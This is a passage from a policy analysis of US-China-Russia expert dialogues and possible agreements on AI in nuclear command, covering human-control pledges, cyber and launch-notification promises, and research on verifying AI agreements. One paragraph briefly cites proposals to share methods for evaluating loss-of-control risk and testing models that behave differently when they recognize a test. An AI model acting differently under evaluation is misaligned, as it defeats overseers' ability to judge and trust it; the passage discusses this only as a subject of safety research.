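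But the idea came from outside the dialogue, at least on the American side. The commission had recommended it three years before the teams reported their agreement, and the US government had adopted it 18 months before. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when the 2022 nuclear policy came out, and later joined the dialogue. The principle may well have come to the unofficial talks from the American government. The experts may also have discussed it privately before 2024, but they have published no record of this.

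Kahl told a Brookings audience in January 2025 that participants in the dialogue had agreed on human control and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the agreement had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further at the same event and said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the glossaries appeared only 11 weeks before Lima, after the teams had reported their agreement, and the American one has no entry for nuclear command.

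The governments also had an official route to the same result. A year before Lima, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) discussed nuclear command as a likely subject for their talks. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks before the two leaders agreed. American diplomats presumably used those months to press for the statement.

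The United States and China could probably have reached their Lima agreement without the dialogue, but the dialogue most plausibly made it easier for China to agree. Chinese officials could learn from their own experts that the Americans would accept a short principle without inspections, and that this principle would not restrict AI elsewhere in the command system. Proving that the dialogue helped would take a Chinese memo or memoir that mentions it, and none is public.

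Participants make similar claims about other events. One told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the 2023 Woodside summit without unofficial talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The claim is credible, but the participant is anonymous. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks of May 2024. If so, it prepared them poorly, since Hass, who takes part in the dialogue himself, called Geneva "shambolic" and said the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

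The 2026 incident channel is even harder to attribute, because so many people had proposed something similar before it was announced that no single dialogue can be credited with it. The scientists in Venice had called for incident reporting in 2024, and Chan proposed an AI hotline in February 2026. On September 24, the day before the White House announced the channel, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quoted Sun as saying the governments should name responsible departments and decide which incidents require notice.

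### Criticisms and replies

Critics complain that the same few people attend. CISS hosts the Chinese side of both the Brookings dialogue and the European one. The five people who wrote CISS's June 2026 report had all previously appeared in the Brookings dialogue's public discussion or joint essays. China-US Focus criticizes such talks for including mostly foreign-policy and military specialists and too few scientists and people from industry.

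The organizers see continuity as a strength. Meserole said that relationships built over dinners before the pandemic kept the talks going when they moved online. Xiao Qian said that more than 20 Chinese experts contribute between meetings, even if they do not attend every round. Both points are fair, but these few dozen people will eventually retire, and the trust among them is useful to a government only if it listens to them.

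Another doubt is whether Chinese participants can speak freely. CISS does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, and its published essays tend to blame Washington for the rivalry. Yet its experts disagreed publicly in January 2025 over whether AI would soon match human abilities in general. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and did not mind, because a report sent that way would reach the Chinese government faster. That may help the Americans send messages, but it doesn't show that the replies they hear are candid. Still, someone who can only repeat official policy can explain it accurately.

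Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry that talks on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what a country's models can do. They recommend topics that avoid these risks. Testing procedures and definitions are fairly safe, which may partly explain why the dialogues have produced so many of them.

Serving military officers are mostly absent from these dialogues. Schneider said that nobody in the Brookings dialogue could speak for either country's military, and that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish policies like the Pentagon's. Former American officials try to fill the gap. The team that went to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back. One member described telling old colleagues about the talks "over a beer", but could only hope that the Chinese were doing the same. CISS and HD seem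 to agree that the absence of officers is a problem, since they recommended inviting defense officials to future China-Europe meetings as observers.

The dialogues' weakest point is measuring what they achieve. Organizers count rounds, essays and glossary entries, which measure only activity, and none of the main dialogues seems to have published an independent evaluation. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that the Brookings dialogue had met its original goal of building understanding among experts, but admitted that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Edelman would say that a dialogue only has to supply better ideas than officials would otherwise have. That is a reasonable standard for something that costs so little, but nobody is checking whether the dialogues meet it. Organizers could start by asking each team, before and after a round, to predict how the other would define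 a term or respond to an accident, and then publishing how often the predictions were right.

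## Which steps could lead from awareness to agreement?

Proposals for managing AI risks between the United States, China and Russia range from an agreed list of terms to a treaty with inspectors. The easier steps require little of governments because they mostly involve things already made public. The harder steps would require a government to give something up or let a rival look at systems it has spent decades hiding. The table lists eight steps, roughly from easiest to hardest, with what each country has done or said about them.

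| Step | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Joined the 2022 glossary of nuclear terms | Joined the same glossary | Joined it too, but resists defining human control |
| Briefings on doctrine and testing | Publishes its nuclear policy | Publishes little about its command systems | Wants nuclear states to discuss AI among themselves |
| Exchange of methods for evaluating models | Expects one with China | Has agreed to exchange views on AI risks | No known position |
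| Parallel statements on human control | 2022 pledge and Lima | Lima | None known that mentions AI |
| No cyberattacks on nuclear command | No known promise | No known promise | No known promise |
| Notification duties | Missile notices with Russia, AI incident channel planned with China | Missile notices with Russia, AI incident channel planned with the US | Missile notices with both |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Voted against the UN text | Abstained | Voted against |
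| Binding treaty | Opposes global AI governance | Wants a central UN role in AI, but rejects three-way nuclear limits | Resists binding rules on autonomous weapons |

### Terms, briefings and tests

Writing shared definitions takes specialists and patience. The glossary of nuclear terms took about ten years. The specialists reveal almost nothing if they use invented weapons as examples. A government can't really breach a definition, but it can agree to one and then use the word differently, which the other side would notice.

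RSIS lists terms that still need work, including "human control" and "oversight". Its own definition of AI in nuclear command covers systems trained on large datasets but not those that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, the Soviet Perimeter system contained no AI, at least as its designers described it, so a ban on AI in launch decisions would not affect it. An automatic launcher that follows fixed rules could be just as dangerous as one that uses AI. Negotiators might therefore do better to define what counts as an automatic decision, whatever software makes it.

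Briefings on doctrine and testing would need serving officers, who have mostly been absent from the talks. An officer could explain how crews learn to question a computer's assessment, or what tests a program must pass before it enters service, without identifying the program. The main risk is that a careful listener could work out where the system is weak. The other side could check a briefing against published manuals and the forces' behavior in exercises, but a well-prepared false one might go unnoticed for years.

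Exchanging methods for evaluating models is the step American officials have described most clearly. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan gave two examples of useful subjects: how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test models that may behave differently when they recognize a test. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public.

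American and Chinese testers could begin by running the same harmless test on a model that anyone can download and comparing their results. If the results differed, at least one method would be unreliable. Neither side would reveal anything about its own best models. A government could still hand over a deliberately weak method, but the recipient would probably find out by trying it.

Chinese models are also catching up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year, China Daily reports. Benchmarks are a rough measure, but if the gap is that small, Chinese testers have more to offer in an exchange. American officials may also become more reluctant to share anything that could help narrow it further.

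### What the 2022 pledge covers

Governments make parallel statements separately but in similar words. They avoid negotiating over enforcement, and each can say that it conceded nothing. Statements on human control of nuclear weapons are the best example.

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The promise was one of nine measures in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty. The three governments called the promise consistent with their long-standing policy, so none of them had to change anything.

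Their promise covered more than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima two years later, which applied only to "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Resolution 80/23 covers more than either. The table shows how each text seems to apply to the steps between a sensor reading and an explosion.

| Stage | 2022 pledge | Lima statement | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting satellite and radar data | Only if "critical" | No | Yes |
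| Judging whether an attack is real | Probably | No | Yes |
| Choosing targets and preparing plans | Only if "critical" | No | Probably |
| Advising the leader | Probably | No | Probably |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing on the order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guiding the weapon after launch | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The three governments did not define "critical", and much depends on what the word covers. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 sensor readings a day and passes the 20 that look most like missiles to an officer. The officer controls what happens to those 20, but nobody looks at the other 9,980. A government could say in good faith that filtering out noise is not a critical action, even though the program selects everything the officer sees and passes on only the most alarming readings.

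Targeting raises a different problem, because planners do most of it long before a crisis. Software could match weapons to thousands of sites, and a president could later approve the plan without knowing that the software had misidentified a civilian shelter as a command post. If a program narrows dozens of possible responses to three, a leader still chooses among them, but the program has ruled out all the others. A government could allow both uses without breaking the Lima promise. Under the 2022 pledge, it would at least have to argue that the software's part was not critical.

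"Control and involvement" is vague too, since an officer who presses a button when told to is involved. In the same paper, the three governments also promised a deliberate process that gives leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do. That promise may be more useful for AI, because a person who has only 30 seconds to decide has little control over the decision.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of Resolution 80/23, cites the 2022 wording but attributes it only to France and Britain. It mentions the United States separately, for the Lima statement. The drafters may have wanted to name each country only once, but someone reading only the resolution would think that the United States had made the narrower promise. The Trump administration could clear this up by repeating the 2022 wording, but does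 not seem to have done so.

The Assembly wants nuclear-armed states to publish national policies, which could be more informative than another general promise. A useful policy might require trained officers to compare any computer assessment with data from a separately built system before treating it as confirmation of an attack. Publishing such a rule would reveal very little about the sensors and would address the early stages that the Lima statement did not cover.

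Nobody outside a government could reliably detect a breach of any of these promises, though a leak or a defector might expose one years later. The promises mostly work by giving officers and officials in each government something to cite against a colleague who proposes more automation.

The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen has not helped much. Reuters, in a report published by AsiaOne, paraphrased him as mentioning human involvement "and other safeguards" in military uses of AI, but he does not seem to have named the other safeguards. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

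### Leaving command systems alone

A promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would do more than a statement on human control, because it would restrain something governments may want to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Reshaping risk reduction* (2026) lists the vulnerability of command networks to human error and cyberattack among the reasons that nuclear risks are growing. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a catalogue of possible measures, groups information technology and AI under one heading. This grouping makes sense because a hacked warning program and a badly trained one can produce the same false alarm.

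The United States and Russia have both treated attacks on these systems as extremely serious. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on American command or warning systems. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Both countries have threatened anyone who attacks their systems, but neither has promised to stay out of the other's.

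A government would have to restrain its intelligence agencies to keep such a promise. They want access to a rival's command network because it might give the earliest warning of an attack. The two sides could agree to allow watching and ban only changing or blocking data, but a government that found an intruder could not easily tell whether it was there only to watch.

They would also have to say which networks were off-limits. India and Pakistan solved a similar problem for their nuclear facilities, which they agreed in 1988 not to attack. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, through several crises. A list of networks would be more sensitive than a list of large buildings that satellites can already see. The United States and Russia could instead describe a category, such as any system that warns of missile attack, and leave intruders to recognize such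 systems themselves. An intruder who failed to recognize one could still cause a crisis, but the agencies would at least have orders to leave.

A victim might detect a breach by finding malicious software in its network. It would then have to work out who put it there, which can take months, and other intruders could go undetected.

### Did the 2015 hacking agreement work?

The United States and China have already tried an unverified promise about hacking. On September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement had no inspectors or penalties, and it did not ban spying for national security.

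Intrusions did fall. FireEye counted about 60 active break-ins in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the steepest drop came in the months just before the two presidents met, so it is hard to credit the agreement with the whole decline.

There are several other explanations for the drop in hacking. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, which showed that the United States could identify individual hackers. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also fighting corruption in the armed forces, where some hackers were probably stealing for private customers, and he reorganized the military's cyber units at the end of that year. Finally, some of the hacking may have moved to more skillful groups that FireEye did not see. FireEye warned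 that the remaining attacks might be fewer but more sophisticated.

The agreement did not stop every hacking attempt, even at first. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement. The first attempt came the next day. These attempts might have come from units that had not yet received new orders.

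The later relapse was clearer. Rob Joyce, an NSA official, described it in November 2018, though he also said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China may have seen less reason to keep a promise it had made partly to avoid sanctions.

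The promise probably helped for a while because the United States backed it with a credible threat. Sanctions alone might have achieved much of the same reduction in hacking, but the agreement gave Xi a respectable way to order it. The promise did not hold by itself once the threat was no longer tied to hacking and Washington was imposing tariffs anyway.

The 2015 case was also easier than most of the proposals about AI. Hundreds of companies were watching their own networks, and security firms made money by finding intruders and publishing what they found. Nobody outside a government is watching how its warning software reaches a conclusion. But the 2015 promise shared a weakness with the proposal on nuclear command, which is that it prohibited a purpose rather than an act. Investigators who caught a hacker with stolen designs still had to show that the designs were meant for a company and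 not for the military.

### Duties to notify

Notification duties go further than a voluntary warning line because a country that fails to notify the other breaks the agreement. The best model is the American-Russian agreement on missile launches. Each country discloses only the planned date, the launch area and the impact area of a launch. Each side's satellites can detect an unannounced launch, which makes this promise easier to check than most others between the two countries.

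A comparable duty for AI would have to cover events that the other side can see. For instance, the three countries could give notice before testing an uncrewed vehicle that can carry a nuclear weapon, or explain afterward if faulty software had put missile units on alert. Satellites might detect the units' trucks leaving their garages, so a government that hid the alert could be caught. If countries had to report every failure in warning software, compliance would be nearly impossible to check, and the reports would reveal to a rival when the system was not working.

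China and the United States still lack a basic standing agreement to notify each other of missile launches, although China gave the United States some notice before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. Launch notices would fit well into the work on military crisis communications that the two governments have promised to speed up.

A notification duty may be easier to accept in practice than a promise about cyberattacks, although it is harder in principle because a government has to keep doing something. The United States and Russia have exchanged launch notices for more than 35 years but have never promised not to hack each other's command systems.

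### Why software is hard to inspect

A real limit on AI in nuclear command might ban the use of machine learning to judge whether an attack is under way, or require two separately built systems to agree before an alert reaches a president. To negotiate such a limit, each country would have to reveal some of how warnings travel from its satellites to its president. Many military officers would refuse to share this information, because a rival could use it to plan an attack on the warning system.

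Checking compliance with the limit would be even harder. Inspectors cannot count software as they count missile silos, and its owner can copy it in seconds. A government could show inspectors an approved program and install a different one hours later.

Even an inspector with the real program might not learn enough. Engineers cannot tell what a trained network will do by reading it, so they have to test it, and they may not think to test the dangerous case. The program's role also depends on the people using it. The same software could be a minor aid in one command center and in effect determine the decisions in another, where tired officers approve whatever appears on the screen. To find out which, an inspector would need to watch the officers during a crisis, which no government would allow.

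In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that formal arms control treaties should be reciprocal and verifiable. By that standard, they could not yet sign a treaty on AI in nuclear command, because nobody has a good way to verify compliance.

### What verification research has found

Verification looks more promising for the largest civilian models, because training them takes huge numbers of specialized chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives one of the most detailed accounts of how such verification could work. It draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts.

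They divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the work a country declares is what it claims to be, and that the country is not doing other work in secret. The paper proposes six layers of evidence for this:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use;
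- programs for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence gathering.

The power sensors would help inspectors detect undeclared computing. In a hypothetical data center, 10,000 chips run for 90 days, which gives 900,000 chip-days. The owner declares 600,000 for training a model and 250,000 for serving customers. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the training on their own computers to confirm that it happened as described. If the sensor readings indicate that every chip was busy the whole time, 50,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, enough to run 1,000 chips for 50 days. But a 5% error in that estimate would be 45,000 chip-days, which would explain most of the gap, so the inspectors could not accuse anyone with much confidence.

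Several layers of verification are better than one. If six layers each had an independent, even chance of catching a violation, together they would catch about 98% of violations. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. On their own, the three layers that depend on people would catch about 88% under the same assumptions. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

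*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar view of the technology. Many of the ideal verification methods are not yet feasible, but the paper argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for them. Such inspections would be politically difficult because the United States and China would have to let a rival's inspectors into the data centers that hold their companies' most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose those secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to very large projects and using methods that keep the models, data and code confidential.

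For nuclear risk, the paper's most important limit is that it covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A program that classifies radar signals could need far less, perhaps a few ordinary servers inside a military base, and no method for monitoring chips would reliably find it. The best work on verifying AI agreements therefore applies to the US-China competition over advanced models, but hardly at all to the promise governments have been most willing to make, which is to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

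A treaty's rules could also be inadequate. Inspectors might confirm that a model scored below an agreed level on a test for biological weapons knowledge, but the model could still be dangerous if the test was poor. Exchanging evaluation methods would be useful preparation, because a treaty would need tests that both countries' scientists accept.

Trump's opposition to global regulation also makes a binding treaty unlikely soon. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that Russia stalled the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked if arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data to negotiate arms control, and he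 preferred to discuss standards and guidelines.

### Would small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of small steps expect each one to make the next easier. Chan would begin with a "piecemeal solution and build this as we go along", and Bessent has said that the need to manage new risks together will grow as the technology advances, according to The Straits Times. For example, officials who have agreed on what counts as an incident can write a notification rule more quickly, and scientists who have compared tests know which ones a treaty could use.

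Skeptics worry that small steps will replace harder ones, much as critics of the incident channel fear it would make leaders complacent. Governments seem aware of this objection. In the 2022 paper, the three Western nuclear powers wrote that reducing risks does not replace their obligation to disarm, and the UN General Assembly included a similar line in Resolution 80/23. These statements do not prevent governments from taking small steps in place of harder ones.

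The history of nuclear testing supports both views. After the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the fallout that had alarmed the public largely stopped, and so did much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. On the other hand, seismologists from many countries began working together in Geneva in 1976 on ways to detect underground tests. They ran several international trials and had the basis of a monitoring system ready when governments negotiated a complete ban in the 1990s. The resulting treaty has still not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

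The partial ban reduced the demand for a larger agreement, while the seismologists' work made one possible. A reasonable test for any small step on AI is therefore whether it produces something a later agreement would need. Definitions, comparisons of test methods and launch notices all pass this test. Repeating that humans will control nuclear weapons mostly does not, unless the governments also say which stages this covers or set a date to discuss them.

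Most small steps are worth taking even if they lead to nothing further. A launch notice, for example, prevents confusion whether or not a treaty follows. The objection that small steps lead nowhere is stronger when a step uses up scarce attention. Trump and Xi had about an hour for everything in Shenzhen, so any time they spent on a familiar sentence about human control left less for missile notices.

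### Which steps suit which countries

Exchanging test methods for civilian models suits the United States and China but offers little to Russia, whose developers are well behind. Definitions of AI incidents also belong in US-China talks. Chan and Sheehan want the first separate round of the new dialogue to set up regular meetings and a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that cross borders. If the two countries ever want verified limits on training the largest models, they could begin by jointly funding research on the sensors and chip features needed for verification, since each would have to trust the equipment.

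For the United States and Russia, briefings on doctrine and additions to existing notices make more sense, because the two countries already have the forms, duty officers and vocabulary. Adding nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles such as Poseidon to the launch notices would be a modest change to the notices themselves, though Russia would probably want something about American missile defenses in return.

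A promise not to attack nuclear command systems would work best if the United States, Russia and China all made it. If only Washington and Moscow did, an American team that found an intruder in a warning network would still have to ask whether the intruder was Chinese, and might blame Russia by mistake. A launch notice agreement between the United States and China would mean that each pair of the three countries had one.

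The United States, China and Russia could also join in the statement on human control, and only Russia would have to say anything new. They could do this in the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen. The meetings of the five recognized nuclear states may be a better place, because Russia prefers that kind of group and Britain and France could introduce the wider 2022 wording. Getting China and Russia to accept the words "informing and executing" would be harder but more useful, because their officers would then have to consider which parts of a warning system are critical.
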